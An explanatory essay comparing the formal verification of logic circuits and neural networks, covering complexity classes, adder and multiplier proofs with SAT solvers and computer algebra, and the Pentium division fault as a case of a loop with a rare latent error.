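# Why a recurrent, densely connected neural network is so much harder to verify than a logic circuit

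## What it means to verify a circuit or a neural network

Formal verification means proving, by mathematics or exhaustive search, that a system meets a written specification on every permitted input. The specification states precisely which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. Chip designers use these methods every day. Researchers have had less success applying them to neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numbers that a training algorithm adjusts. The proofs cover small networks, or narrow properties of somewhat larger ones. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) says that scaling to networks of more than a few million neurons remains a challenge.

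One could conclude from this record that verification, though routine for small logic circuits, is impractical for a large network whose units nearly all influence one another and whose outputs feed back into later steps. Judging that claim requires some vocabulary and a clear idea of what a proof about such a system would establish.

### Circuits and networks

A combinational circuit is a logic circuit without memory, so its output depends only on its present input. Its parts are gates, which compute AND, OR or NOT of true-or-false signals. The formula

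y = (s AND a) OR ((NOT s) AND b)

describes a small one, which passes on a when the switch s is true and b when it is false. Three inputs make 2³ = 8 cases, and anyone can check them all by hand.

A sequential circuit, such as a counter, stores some bits and at each clock tick computes new ones from the old ones and the current input. With k stored bits, the circuit can be in up to 2ᵏ states. An engineer who wants to know whether it ever reaches a bad state has to reason about input sequences of any length.

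The neural counterpart of the combinational circuit is the feedforward network, a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights A, adds a list of constants b and applies a simple function to each result. A common choice for that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which gives

y = ReLU(Ax + b).

Each entry of y is the output of one unit, or neuron. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of university lecture notes, gives an example small enough to read. It takes two numbers, has three hidden units, and computes

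ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms always add up to x₂, so the whole expression equals the larger of the two inputs. Bollig then keeps the wiring but changes the weights to values such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13, which look much more like the result of training. The new network gives 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. He remarks that it is less clear what function this second network computes.

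A recurrent network carries a hidden state h, again a list of numbers, from step to step and uses it in computing the next state:

hₜ = ReLU(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b).

Here W and U are weight matrices, and a further layer computes the output from hₜ. The network is structured like a sequential circuit, with numbers in place of bits. Bollig suggests viewing such a network as an automaton with infinitely many states, because each entry of h can be any real number. On a physical computer the number of states is finite, but this doesn't help much because a hidden state of 100 32-bit numbers has 2³²⁰⁰ possible values.

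### Proof and testing

Testing means running a system on some inputs and comparing the results with the specification. Testing may reveal a counterexample, an input on which the system violates the specification. If it reveals none, the system may still fail on an untried input, whereas a proof covers every input the specification permits.

Bollig's second network shows the difference on a small scale. Its output can never fall below 0.07, because the three weights leading into the output are all positive, ReLU never produces a negative value, and the constant added at the end is 0.07. The network therefore cannot return the larger of any two negative numbers. For −1 and −2, it gives about 1.07. No number of tests on positive pairs could establish this, and a tester who tried only those would probably conclude that the network returns roughly the larger number.

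Exhaustive testing is also a proof, when there are few enough possible inputs to test them all. It is the obvious method for the eight-case circuit above. But there are 256^1,800,000 possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels with 256 levels for each of three colours, a number with more than four million digits, which is far too many to test.

For neural networks the property to prove usually has the form

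x ∈ D_in ⟹ f(x) ∈ D_out,

where f is the network: whenever the input lies in one set, the output lies in another. The best-known instance is local robustness, the property that small changes to one given input do not change the network's answer. Take a photograph that a network labels as a stop sign. D_in is then the set of images that differ from it by at most some small amount ε in every pixel, and D_out is the set of outputs that rank "stop sign" first. This is a long way short of a statement that the network recognises stop signs. Bollig explains why researchers settle for it: to write down mathematically when a picture shows a dog is extremely hard, and anyone who could do it would probably not need the network.

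The program that looks for the proof is called a verifier, and it can answer "true", "false" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines completeness slightly differently, as returning "true" for every true property, but for a sound verifier the practical meaning is close. Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound. As the paper points out, a program that searches for counterexamples and answers "true" when it finds none is complete, although this amounts to testing.

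Many practical verifiers give up completeness for speed. They compute a range guaranteed to contain every value a unit can take, rather than the exact set of values. If the property holds over the whole range, it holds for the network. If the range is too loose, the result is inconclusive, even though the property may well be true. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, describes this outcome for methods of this type.

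Verifiers are software and can have bugs. On hard problems nobody may know the right answer, so a verifier can wrongly report that a property holds without anyone noticing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the report on a yearly contest between verifiers, describes a set of problems that the team behind one leading verifier built to catch such errors. Each problem has a deliberately hidden counterexample, so any tool that reports that the property holds probably has a bug.

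A sound proof about a neural network may also fail to hold for the deployed network, because most verifiers treat f as a function on real numbers, while the deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which comes out as 0 in double precision when the machine works from left to right and rounds down, and as 1 when it does the subtraction first. This gap hardly arises for a logic circuit, since the model and the device both work in bits.

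### What the complexity classes mean

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve their hardest instances grows with the size of the instance. A method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of that size.

A problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check fast. The standard example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. The certificate is the assignment itself. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete, and programs that decide it are called SAT solvers. For coNP-complete problems, the "no" answers have short certificates instead. Questions of the form "does this hold for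 every input?" tend to be of this kind, because one counterexample is enough to establish a "no", while a proof of "yes" may have to be very long. The claim that NP-complete problems have no fast method is an unproved conjecture, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes as often regarded as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science.

PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and most researchers believe they are harder than NP-complete problems. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly on every instance, even with unlimited time and memory. For a yes-or-no problem of this kind, an algorithm may still be able to confirm one of the two answers whenever it is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity*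 gives an example from logic. A procedure that lists the valid formulas one by one will eventually confirm any valid formula, but someone waiting on an invalid one might never find out that it is invalid.

The systems above fall into these classes as follows; the two results for networks are in Bollig's notes.

| System | Typical question | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Combinational circuit | Do two circuits agree on every input? | coNP-complete |
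| Sequential circuit | Can it ever reach a forbidden state? | PSPACE-complete |
| Feedforward ReLU network | Does a property hold for every input? | coNP-complete |
| Recurrent network | Does any input sequence score at least one half? | Undecidable |

Without the bend in the ReLU function, every layer would be linear, and checking whether some input from one region leads to an output in another would reduce to linear programming, which has fast methods.

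Verifying a combinational circuit and verifying a feedforward network are in the same worst-case complexity class, yet engineers routinely verify large circuits and hardly ever verify large networks. Worst-case complexity is evidently a poor guide to how hard verification is in practice. Vardi (2014), in *Boolean Satisfiability*, makes the same point about SAT. Theorists have shown that current solving methods must take exponential time on certain families of formulas, but solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with millions of variables. Vardi adds that researchers do not understand why the solvers' heuristics work so well, or why they work less well in some areas. So the NP-hardness of network verification does not by itself show that it is impractical, and the success of SAT solvers on circuits does not show that similar methods will work on networks.

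### Five features that may set the cost

If the complexity class does not explain the difference, something more particular about the systems must. There are five candidates.

- The number of possible inputs and states. This rules out trying every case, but it does not rule out a proof, as Bollig's 0.07 argument shows for infinitely many inputs at once.
- Memory and feedback. When a system's state feeds into its next step, a proof has to hold after any number of steps, and a small error or a loose bound at one step can grow at the next.
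- Dense coupling, which is wiring in which most units of one layer or step influence most units of the next. A logic gate typically reads two or three signals. A unit in a fully connected layer reads every unit in the layer before, so two such layers of 1,000 units have a million weights between them. An engineer can often cut a circuit into blocks with few wires between them and prove something about each block, but a dense layer has no obvious place to cut.
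- The absence of a designer's intended structure. Whoever designs a circuit has a reason for each part of it, and those reasons can serve as intermediate steps in a proof. Bollig's first network has such reasons and his second, with identical wiring, has none that anyone can read off.
- The absence of a full specification. "The output is the sum of the two inputs" leaves nothing out. No comparable sentence exists for "the picture shows a dog", so a proof about an image classifier can only cover fragments such as local robustness.

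A large recurrent network has all five features, so we cannot tell from its difficulty alone which of them make it hard to verify. Other systems have only some of these features. A 64-bit adder has an enormous number of possible inputs but none of the other four features, and engineers prove it correct. A small network for aircraft collision avoidance has dense wiring and learned weights but no memory. A recurrent speech network has dense wiring, learned weights and feedback.

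A latent fault is a wrong behaviour triggered only by inputs that testing rarely or never produces. Bollig's second network has one if its testers use only positive numbers. Such a fault may do no harm for years and then surface after a distribution shift, when different inputs occur more or less often in use than they did in training or testing. A test result is in effect an estimate of how often the system fails on inputs like the tested ones, so it loses its value when the inputs change. A proof does not depend on how often inputs occur, so it still applies after the shift if the new inputs lie inside the set it covered. For example, a local robustness proof around one photograph of a road in sunlight gives no guarantee for the same road in fog.

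A fair reading of "impractical" in the claim is that verifying useful properties takes too much work with known methods. This doesn't mean that proof is impossible in principle. A network on a real computer accepts only finitely many inputs of a given length, so a search through all of them would eventually end, though far too late to be useful. Undecidability means only that no single method works for every recurrent network, and a proof for a particular one may still be easy. "Useful" is less precise. The theorem that an output never falls below 0.07 is true and took a few lines to prove, but it doesn't help a user who needs to know that the network returns the larger of two numbers. A practical proof of a property that users do depend on, for a large, densely connected recurrent network, would count against the claim.

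## Adders and multipliers: circuits proved correct for every input

The adder is the simplest example of how a proof can cover more inputs than anyone could test, because the number of possible inputs is the only thing that makes it hard to verify.

The building block is the full adder, a circuit that adds three bits: x and y, the digits of two binary numbers in one column, and z, the carry from the column before. The total lies between 0 and 3, so two output bits can express it, a sum bit s worth 1 and a carry bit c worth 2. The specification is

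2c + s = x + y + z,

and the usual gates compute

s = x XOR y XOR z,

c = (x AND y) OR (z AND (x XOR y)),

where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Three inputs make eight cases.

| x | y | z | x + y + z | c | s | 2c + s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
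| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The fourth column and the last agree in every row, so the cell is correct.

A 64-bit ripple-carry adder is a row of 64 such cells, with each cell's carry output wired to the next cell's carry input. It takes two 64-bit numbers, a and b, and an initial carry. That is 129 bits, so there are 2¹²⁹, or about 7 × 10³⁸, possible inputs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take roughly 2 × 10²² years, more than a trillion times the age of the universe.

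Induction on the carry avoids the search. Number the bits from 0, and let Aᵢ be the number formed by the lowest i bits of a, and Bᵢ and Sᵢ the same for b and for the sum. After i cells, the claim is that

Sᵢ + 2ⁱcᵢ = Aᵢ + Bᵢ + c₀.

For i = 0 this reduces to c₀ = c₀. Suppose it holds for some i. The truth table guarantees that the next cell satisfies 2cᵢ₊₁ + sᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ. Multiply that equation by 2ⁱ and add it to the claim. The term 2ⁱcᵢ then appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

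Sᵢ₊₁ + 2ⁱ⁺¹cᵢ₊₁ = Aᵢ₊₁ + Bᵢ₊₁ + c₀,

the same claim for i + 1. A statement like this, which holds at the start and which each step preserves, is an invariant. At i = 64 it is the specification of the whole adder.

Eight rows and a few lines of algebra replace 7 × 10³⁸ tests, and the same proof works for an adder of any width. But the proof relies on knowing from the designer's plan which wires are the carries and that the cells are all alike. It is also easier because only one wire joins each cell to the next.

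### Checking one circuit against another

Ripple-carry adders are slow because a carry may have to travel through all 64 cells before the top sum bit is right. Faster designs compute the carries separately, before the sums, and are not a row of identical cells. An engineer can still prove such an adder correct by equivalence checking, which means showing that it agrees with a ripple-carry adder on every input.

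Kaufmann, Biere and Kauers (2020), in *SAT, Computer Algebra, Multipliers*, describe the standard construction, known as a miter. It feeds the same inputs to both adders, joins each pair of corresponding outputs with an XOR gate, and combines the results with OR gates. The final output is 1 exactly when the two adders differ somewhere. A program then translates the joined circuit into a formula, gate by gate. For example, the gate x = a AND b becomes

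(NOT x OR a) AND (NOT x OR b) AND (x OR NOT a OR NOT b),

which is true only when x has the right value. One more condition requires the final output to be 1, and the whole formula goes to a SAT solver. If the solver finds a satisfying assignment, it has found an input on which the adders disagree. If it reports that there is none, the adders are equivalent. Kaufmann and colleagues observed that SAT solvers have little trouble with this when both circuits are adders.

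Equivalence checkers usually make the problem easier by looking for internal points where the two designs agree. They run both circuits on random inputs, record the pairs of internal wires that always had equal values, and try to prove each pair equal, starting near the inputs. Once the checker proves a pair equal, it can treat the two wires as one, and the next proof only has to cover the gates between that pair and the next. In two adders, the carries are natural candidates for these pairs. The method doesn't help if the two designs have no intermediate values in common.

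Another tool is the binary decision diagram, a flowchart for one output bit. Each node tests one input bit and branches on 0 or 1, and every path ends at the output value. Bryant, in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation*, added restrictions on the order of the tests. If every path follows the same order and the program merges identical parts, each function has exactly one diagram, so two circuits are equivalent precisely when their diagrams are the same. The algorithms take time proportional to the size of the diagrams. That size is exponential in the worst case, but Bryant noted that many functions in typical applications have diagrams of reasonable size.

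Addition is one of these if the diagram tests the bits in the right order. If it tests a₀, b₀, a₁, b₁ and so on, it only has to distinguish a carry of 0 from a carry of 1 between columns, so a few nodes per column are enough. If it tests all of a before any of b, it has to distinguish all 2⁶⁴ values of a.

### Why multipliers are harder

Combinational circuits are still hard to verify in general. Any logical formula can be built as a circuit and compared with a circuit whose output is always 0. The two are equivalent exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula, so a fast method for checking equivalence would also solve SAT. This is why equivalence checking is coNP-complete.

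The difficulty arises in practice with multiplication. In *On the complexity of VLSI implementations and graph representations of Boolean functions*, Bryant (1991) proved that decision diagrams for multiplication grow exponentially with the width of the numbers, whatever the order of the input bits. In an adder, one carry bit summarises all the lower columns, but a middle digit of a product depends on so many pairs of input bits that no comparably small summary exists.

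SAT solvers also do badly on multipliers. Kaufmann (2020) recounts in the doctoral thesis *Formal Verification of Multiplier Circuits using Computer Algebra* that the SAT Competition of 2016 included a large set of multiplier problems, and that even small multipliers were very hard. This led to the conjecture that every resolution proof for multipliers is exponentially long. Resolution is the rule that derives (A OR B) from (A OR x) and (B OR NOT x). When a standard solver proves that a formula has no satisfying assignment, its run corresponds to a proof by resolution. If the conjecture were true, no amount of engineering could make these solvers fast on multipliers.

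The conjecture is false for some properties. *Towards Verifying Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic* (2017) gave short resolution proofs for laws such as xy = yx on simple multipliers. But a short proof helps little if the solver can't find it, and Kaufmann noted in 2020 that the result had yet to reach practice. The 2017 paper left one law open, (xy)z = x(yz). *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026) showed that this law has no short resolution proofs.

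### Turning gates into equations

The most successful automatic methods for multipliers treat the gates as equations between numbers. With 1 for true and 0 for false, NOT v is 1 − v, v AND w is vw, v OR w is v + w − vw, and v XOR w is v + w − 2vw. The specification of an n-bit multiplier is also an equation,

Σ 2ⁱsᵢ − (Σ 2ⁱaᵢ)(Σ 2ⁱbᵢ) = 0,

where the first sum runs over the 2n output bits. A program starts from the left-hand side and replaces each variable by the expression for the gate that computes it, working backwards until only input bits remain. The circuit is correct if and only if everything cancels.

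The full adder is small enough to do by hand. Write g for x XOR y, so that g = x + y − 2xy. Then

s = g + z − 2gz,

c = xy + gz − xygz.

The term xygz is always 0, because x AND y and x XOR y are never both true. Dropping it gives

2c + s = 2xy + g + z = x + y + z.

A program that recognises a full adder can make this replacement in one step, leaving no products. Otherwise, it is left with terms like xygz, which multiply with other terms before they cancel. *Arisca* (Li, Li and Xu, 2026) calls these terms vanishing monomials and counts them among the main causes of exploding expressions. *Avoiding Big Integers* (Hofstadler, Kaufmann and Chen, 2026) mentions intermediate results with millions of terms.

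A simple 64-bit multiplier forms 4,096 products of single bits and adds them up with 3,968 full adders and 64 half adders, which are full adders without the z input. The algebra is easy for such a circuit. But many multipliers end with one of the faster adders, which contain long chains of OR gates. The expression for an OR of n inputs has 2ⁿ − 1 terms, which is already 15 for four inputs.

SAT solvers handle fast adders well but fail on the rest of the multiplier, and the reverse is true of computer algebra. *Verifying Large Multipliers by Combining SAT and Computer Algebra* (Kaufmann, Biere and Kauers, 2019) uses both. Its program, AMulet, replaces any fast adder it finds at the end of the multiplier with a ripple-carry adder. A SAT solver proves that the two adders always give the same outputs, and the algebra proves the simplified multiplier correct.

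Kaufmann's thesis reports that the combined method took between 1 and 11 seconds on each of twelve 64-bit designs. Without the replacement step, six of the twelve were unfinished after an hour. In the two slowest cases, the SAT solver's check of the final adder took nearly all of the 11 seconds.

The method also works for much wider multipliers of simple design:

| Width in bits | Gates | Time |
|---|---|---|
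| 128 | 195,000 | 9 seconds |
| 256 | 782,000 | 86 seconds |
| 512 | 3.1 million | 13 minutes |
| 1,024 | 12.6 million | 1.5 hours |
| 2,048 | 50 million | 19 hours |

Each doubling of the width squares the number of possible inputs, which reaches about 10¹²³³ in the last row. It also quadruples the number of gates and makes the proof take seven to twelve times as long. The time evidently depends on the amount of circuitry and hardly at all on the number of inputs.

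AMulet can also write out its proof so that a separate program can check it, in case AMulet itself has a bug. For a 2,048-bit multiplier, producing the proof took 34 hours and checking it took another 20. The proof file was 1.4 terabytes. The precaution seems reasonable, because Li and colleagues found that RevSCA-2.0, a competing tool, reported some correct multipliers as faulty when its method of recovering the adders failed to preserve the circuit's logic.

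### The same multiplier with its structure blurred

*Towards Formal Verification of Optimized and Industrial Multipliers* attributes the success of the algebraic methods mainly to reverse engineering, in which a program finds the basic building blocks, such as adders, among the gates. This suggests that the methods should work less well when the blocks are hard to find. Chip design software makes them hard to find because it merges and rewrites gates to make a circuit smaller or faster. These changes preserve the circuit's function but remove the boundaries between the adders.

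Li and colleagues measured the effect by optimising 310 different 64-bit multipliers in two standard ways, resyn3 and dc2. Each tool had 10,000 seconds and 32 gigabytes of memory per circuit. The table shows how many multipliers each tool verified.

| Tool | Original | After resyn3 | After dc2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arisca | 310 | 277 | 222 |
| DynPhaseOrderOpt | 299 | 272 | 222 |
| RevSCA-2.0 | 245 | 216 | 170 |
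| AMulet | 243 | 23 | 7 |

This is close to a controlled experiment on the designer's structure, because the inputs and specification are the same across each row and only the arrangement of the gates differs. Arisca is Li and colleagues' own tool, and it tries several configurations in parallel, with extra ones for the optimised circuits, so its lead over the others deserves some caution. But that doesn't explain AMulet's fall from 243 to 7. AMulet finds the final adder by matching patterns, and Li and colleagues observe that it fails to replace the adder when the adder's boundaries are blurred.

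Size cannot explain these failures. Arisca failed on 88 of the 64-bit multipliers after dc2, but AMulet verified a 2,048-bit multiplier, with about a thousand times as many gates as a simple 64-bit one, in 19 hours.

Later tools do more to recover the structure. TalisMan2.0, the program that Hofstadler and colleagues built, examines small groups of gates with up to three inputs and identifies adders by their truth tables, whatever gates they are made of. Where this isn't enough, it takes a larger piece of the circuit, generates sample values for its wires, and solves for linear equations that fit all the samples. A SAT solver then tries to prove each equation. If the solver finds a counterexample, the program adds it to the samples and solves again.

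Uniformly random samples can miss rare cases. An AND of 20 inputs is 1 for only one of about a million input combinations, so it would almost certainly be 0 in every sample and look as if it were always 0. Hofstadler and colleagues used a sampler that finds such rare cases more often. When they switched back to uniform sampling, the program failed on 24 of its 207 test circuits. The program uses a guess only after proving it, so a bad sample wastes time but cannot lead to a false certificate.

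TalisMan2.0 also avoids arithmetic with very large numbers. The specification of a 64-bit multiplier has coefficients as large as 2¹²⁷, so the program calculates only remainders after division by eight different primes of about 16 bits each. A number that is divisible by all eight primes but smaller than their product must be 0, so the remainders are enough to check whether a result is 0. The program verified all 207 circuits, 192 multipliers with their structure intact and 15 optimised ones of 32, 64 and 128 bits, within 300 seconds each. No other tool in the comparison verified them all. However, only 15 of the circuits were optimised, and the results for Arisca suggest that TalisMan2.0 would fail on some circuits in a larger optimised set.

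At the other extreme, a verifier can start with the designer's structure. Temel and Hunt (2021), in *Sound and Automated Verification of Real-World RTL Multipliers*, verified 1,024-bit multipliers in minutes, using software they had proved correct in the theorem prover ACL2. Li and colleagues point out that such methods work only if the circuit description still marks the boundaries between the design's parts.

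These proofs all also depended on an exact specification. Arisca accepts any formula made of additions and multiplications as the specification. It verified a 256-bit adder in 15 milliseconds and a circuit for the dot product of two lists of sixteen 8-bit numbers in about a third of a second. A unit in a neural network computes the same kind of dot product, between its weights and its inputs, before it applies ReLU. Complete proofs are therefore feasible for the arithmetic circuits that run a network, because a one-line formula defines what they should compute, but most of the tasks that networks learn have no such formula.

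## The Pentium division fault: a circuit with a loop and a rare error

A divider has as clear a specification as a multiplier, since the quotient times the divisor must equal the dividend, apart from rounding. But processors usually divide in a loop that feeds the remainder from each step into the next, so a proof has to cover a whole sequence of steps. Intel's Pentium processor, which went on sale in 1993, had a fault in this loop that made a very small fraction of divisions come out wrong. Gwennap (1994), in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, gives an example that anyone with a spreadsheet could try:

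(4195835 / 3145727) × 3145727.

The answer should be 4195835, but a Pentium returned 4195579.

### Division one digit at a time

The Pentium used a division method called SRT, after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, who invented it independently in the 1950s. It resembles long division in base 4, except that the digits of the quotient are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Multiplying by any of these takes little hardware, because doubling a binary number only shifts it by one place.

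Let x be the dividend and d the divisor, both scaled to lie between 1 and 2. The circuit stores a remainder p, which starts at x/4. At each step it multiplies p by 4, finds a digit q in a table and computes

new p = 4p − qd.

The new p goes into the next step, and the digits make up the quotient:

x/d = q₀ + q₁/4 + q₂/16 + …

Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, works through 1.875 divided by 1.

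| Step | 4p | q | New p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.875 | 2 | −0.125 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The quotient is 2 − 1/4 + 2/16 = 1.875. The first digit, 2, is slightly too large, and the negative digit after it corrects for this. The second digit could also have been 0, followed by −2, since 2 + 0 − 2/16 is also 1.875. Because more than one digit often works, the circuit can choose one using only the leading bits of 4p and d, which keeps the table small.

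### One step proves them all

The method works because of an invariant,

|p| ≤ (2/3)d.

At the start, p is x/4, which is less than 1/2, and d is at least 1, so the invariant holds. If it holds before a step, then 4p lies between −(8/3)d and (8/3)d, and the table must supply a digit as follows.

| If 4p lies between | a permitted digit is |
|---|---|
| (4/3)d and (8/3)d | 2 |
| (1/3)d and (5/3)d | 1 |
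| −(2/3)d and (2/3)d | 0 |
| −(5/3)d and −(1/3)d | −1 |
| −(8/3)d and −(4/3)d | −2 |

Each range extends (2/3)d on either side of qd, so subtracting qd leaves a new p between −(2/3)d and (2/3)d. Adjacent ranges overlap, so there is always a permitted digit. If the table always supplies one, the invariant holds after the step, and therefore after any number of steps.

The invariant also shows that the answer is right. Write pₖ for the remainder after k steps. Rearranging the step gives p = (qd + new p)/4, and substituting this repeatedly gives

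x/d = q₀ + q₁/4 + … + qₖ₋₁/4ᵏ⁻¹ + pₖ/(4ᵏ⁻¹d).

The last term is the error. Since |pₖ| is at most (2/3)d, the error is at most (2/3)/4ᵏ⁻¹, a bound that shrinks by a factor of four at each step. According to Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, the Pentium takes 34 steps, enough for the 64 binary digits of the result and a few more for rounding.

Proving the whole loop correct therefore reduces to checking the table. The Pentium's table had 2,048 entries, one for each combination of seven leading bits of 4p and four bits of d.

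### The missing entries

Five entries near the upper limit, where 4p is just below (8/3)d, contained 0 when they should have contained 2. If the circuit uses one of them, it subtracts nothing, and the new p is about (8/3)d, four times its limit of (2/3)d. At the next step 4p is more than 10d, and subtracting 2d still leaves more than 8d. The register is too short for such numbers and drops their leading bits, so the division continues with a wrong remainder and the user gets no warning. Edelman points out that the method, which Gwennap called "somewhat self-correcting", corrects itself only within the overlaps, so the loop never recovers from a digit that is not permitted.

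Intel's white paper, Sharangpani and Barton's *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (1994), attributed the omission to an error in a script that copied the finished table into the chip's circuitry. Shirriff (2024) quotes and rejects this explanation in *Intel's $475 million error*. He examined a faulty chip and a corrected one under a microscope and worked out the contents of both tables from the pattern of transistors. The faulty table lacked 16 entries, 11 of which were harmless because no division ever reached them.

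Shirriff traces all 16 to one mathematical mistake. To save time, the Pentium stores the remainder as two numbers, a sum and a set of carries that it has not yet added in. When it looks up a digit, it adds only their leading bits, so it may read the table one row, or 1/8, too low. Each entry therefore has to be right for two neighbouring rows, and the designers had to lower some of the boundaries in the table by 1/8. The upper limit of the region for digit 2 should have stayed where it was, but lowering it too produces exactly the entries in the faulty table. Pratt had suspected this mistake from the pattern of wrong answers, without opening a chip.

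Shirriff's explanation seems more likely than Intel's, because a copying error is unlikely to leave out only the entries above one misplaced line. He also guesses that Intel's "script" was really the program that computed the table. Janeba's *The Pentium Problem* mentions a third explanation, the claim that someone had wrongly proved that the circuit would never use the missing entries. Robert Colwell, who designed a later Intel processor, wrote that engineers had relied on a faulty proof when they shrank the table. Shirriff doubts this account because Colwell says the Pentium inherited its table from the 486, which had no such table.

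The chip contained a circuit that tested the table by stepping through the addresses and computing a checksum of the contents. The faulty chips passed because the table held what the designers had intended. A check of each entry against the invariant would have failed at all 16 missing entries, including the 11 harmless ones, because the invariant allows some remainders that the circuit never produces. Edelman mentions that Bryant used decision diagrams in 1995 to check such tables in this way, though it was not clear that the program could be applied directly to the Pentium.

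Intel corrected the table by putting a 2 in every unused entry. This removed the jagged boundary, and the circuit then needed 74 rows to produce the table instead of 112.

### Why the loop so rarely reached them

Although five of the 2,048 entries are bad, only about one division in nine billion goes wrong for random operands. Intel confirmed this rate with more than a trillion test cases.

Edelman's analysis explains why the error is rare. He proves that the circuit can read a bad entry only immediately after reading the entry just below it, which he calls the foothold. The foothold's digit is 2, and the remainder cannot increase after a digit of 2. So the true remainder must already belong in the bad row when the circuit reads the foothold, one row too low. At the next step, the remainder must still belong in the bad row, and the circuit must read the correct row. To reach the foothold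 with a large enough remainder, the loop must come from the very top of the region for −1 or −2, with the neglected low bits as large as possible.

These conditions require the divisor's first four binary places after the point to form one of five patterns, and the next six to all be 1. Tim Coe and Ping Tak Peter Tang had found this earlier, and Edelman gave a new proof. The divisor in the spreadsheet example fits, because 3145727 is 3 × 2²⁰ − 1, which in binary is 10 followed by twenty 1s. About one random divisor in 200 meets the condition, and for those divisors only about one dividend in 40 million gives a wrong answer.

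Edelman also shows that the loop cannot reach a bad entry before the ninth step, so the first eight digits are always right. The error is at most about 0.00005 when both numbers lie between 1 and 2.

### How often would users meet the error?

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, encountered the fault while computing with prime numbers. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, one of his check values disagreed with the published figure in June 1994. He searched his 3,000-line program for mistakes and for a while blamed a bug in his compiler. By October he had found that three Pentiums calculated 1/824633702441 incorrectly. Intel's own testers had discovered the fault a few months before, and the company had decided to correct it quietly in new chips.

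After the news spread, Intel estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would encounter an error once every 27,000 years. IBM Research (1994) estimated once every 24 days, and IBM stopped shipping computers with Pentiums.

| | Intel | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed operands | Random bit patterns | Results of decimal arithmetic |
| Chance of error per division | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Divisions per user per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million |
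| Time between errors | 27,000 years | 24 days |

IBM argued that people do not divide by random bit patterns. A computer cannot represent 4.1 or 1.1 exactly in binary, so 4.1 − 1.1 comes out slightly below 3, with the long run of 1s that can trigger the fault when the number is used as a divisor. When IBM's researchers added and subtracted ten random amounts such as $4.57, about one result in 300 was a divisor of this kind.

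This accounts for a factor of 90 between the two estimates. The assumed number of divisions accounts for another factor of 4,200, and IBM's case for its number was weak. Gwennap objected that a recalculating spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions, and that no ordinary user has 4.2 million different numbers to divide in a day. He added that whole numbers, the most common operands, never trigger the fault directly, and that many more users would have noticed errors if IBM had been right. IBM also sold a competing processor. Shirriff mostly sides with Intel and thinks Nicely may have been the only person to notice the fault in actual use.

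But IBM was right that the error rate depends on the operands, and it varies enormously. When Pratt subtracted one millionth from whole numbers below 100 and divided the results by one another, about one division in 400 had a relative error of at least one in a million. A latent fault has no single failure rate, so the figure of "one in nine billion" depends on an assumption about how the Pentium is used.

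On 19 December 1994, Intel offered to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million.

### Loops without a known invariant

The Pentium's divider has about 200 bits of memory for the divisor and the two parts of the remainder, so it has about 2²⁰⁰ possible states. Anyone who knows the invariant can verify the divider without checking those states one by one. For other circuits with feedback, someone first has to find an invariant, which makes sequential circuits harder to verify than combinational ones.

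A fault in a combinational circuit has a short certificate, which is a single bad input. For a sequential circuit, the certificate is a sequence of inputs, which may have to be almost as long as the number of states. An n-bit counter that starts at 0 needs 2ⁿ − 1 ticks before all its bits are 1. For n = 64, this takes more than 580 years at a billion ticks per second. A search for a path to a bad state can take equally long, but it needs little memory, because it can guess a halfway state and then reuse the same memory to look for a path to that state and a path from it. The problem of reaching a forbidden state is therefore in PSPACE. It is also among the hardest problems in that class.

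A model checker explores a circuit's states automatically. It starts from the initial states, adds every state the circuit can reach in one more step, and repeats until no new states appear. If none of these states is forbidden, the circuit is safe. Each additional bit of memory can double the number of states, a problem engineers call state explosion. Storing sets of states as decision diagrams rather than lists often helps, but the diagrams may also grow exponentially.

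Bounded model checking checks only whether the circuit can reach a forbidden state within k steps. The checker unrolls the loop into k copies of the circuit and passes the result to a SAT solver. This is a good way to find bugs, but it proves nothing about later steps unless the circuit always stops within k steps. The Pentium's divider stops after 34 steps, but comparing 34 unrolled copies with the specification would involve a multiplication, which SAT solvers handle badly.

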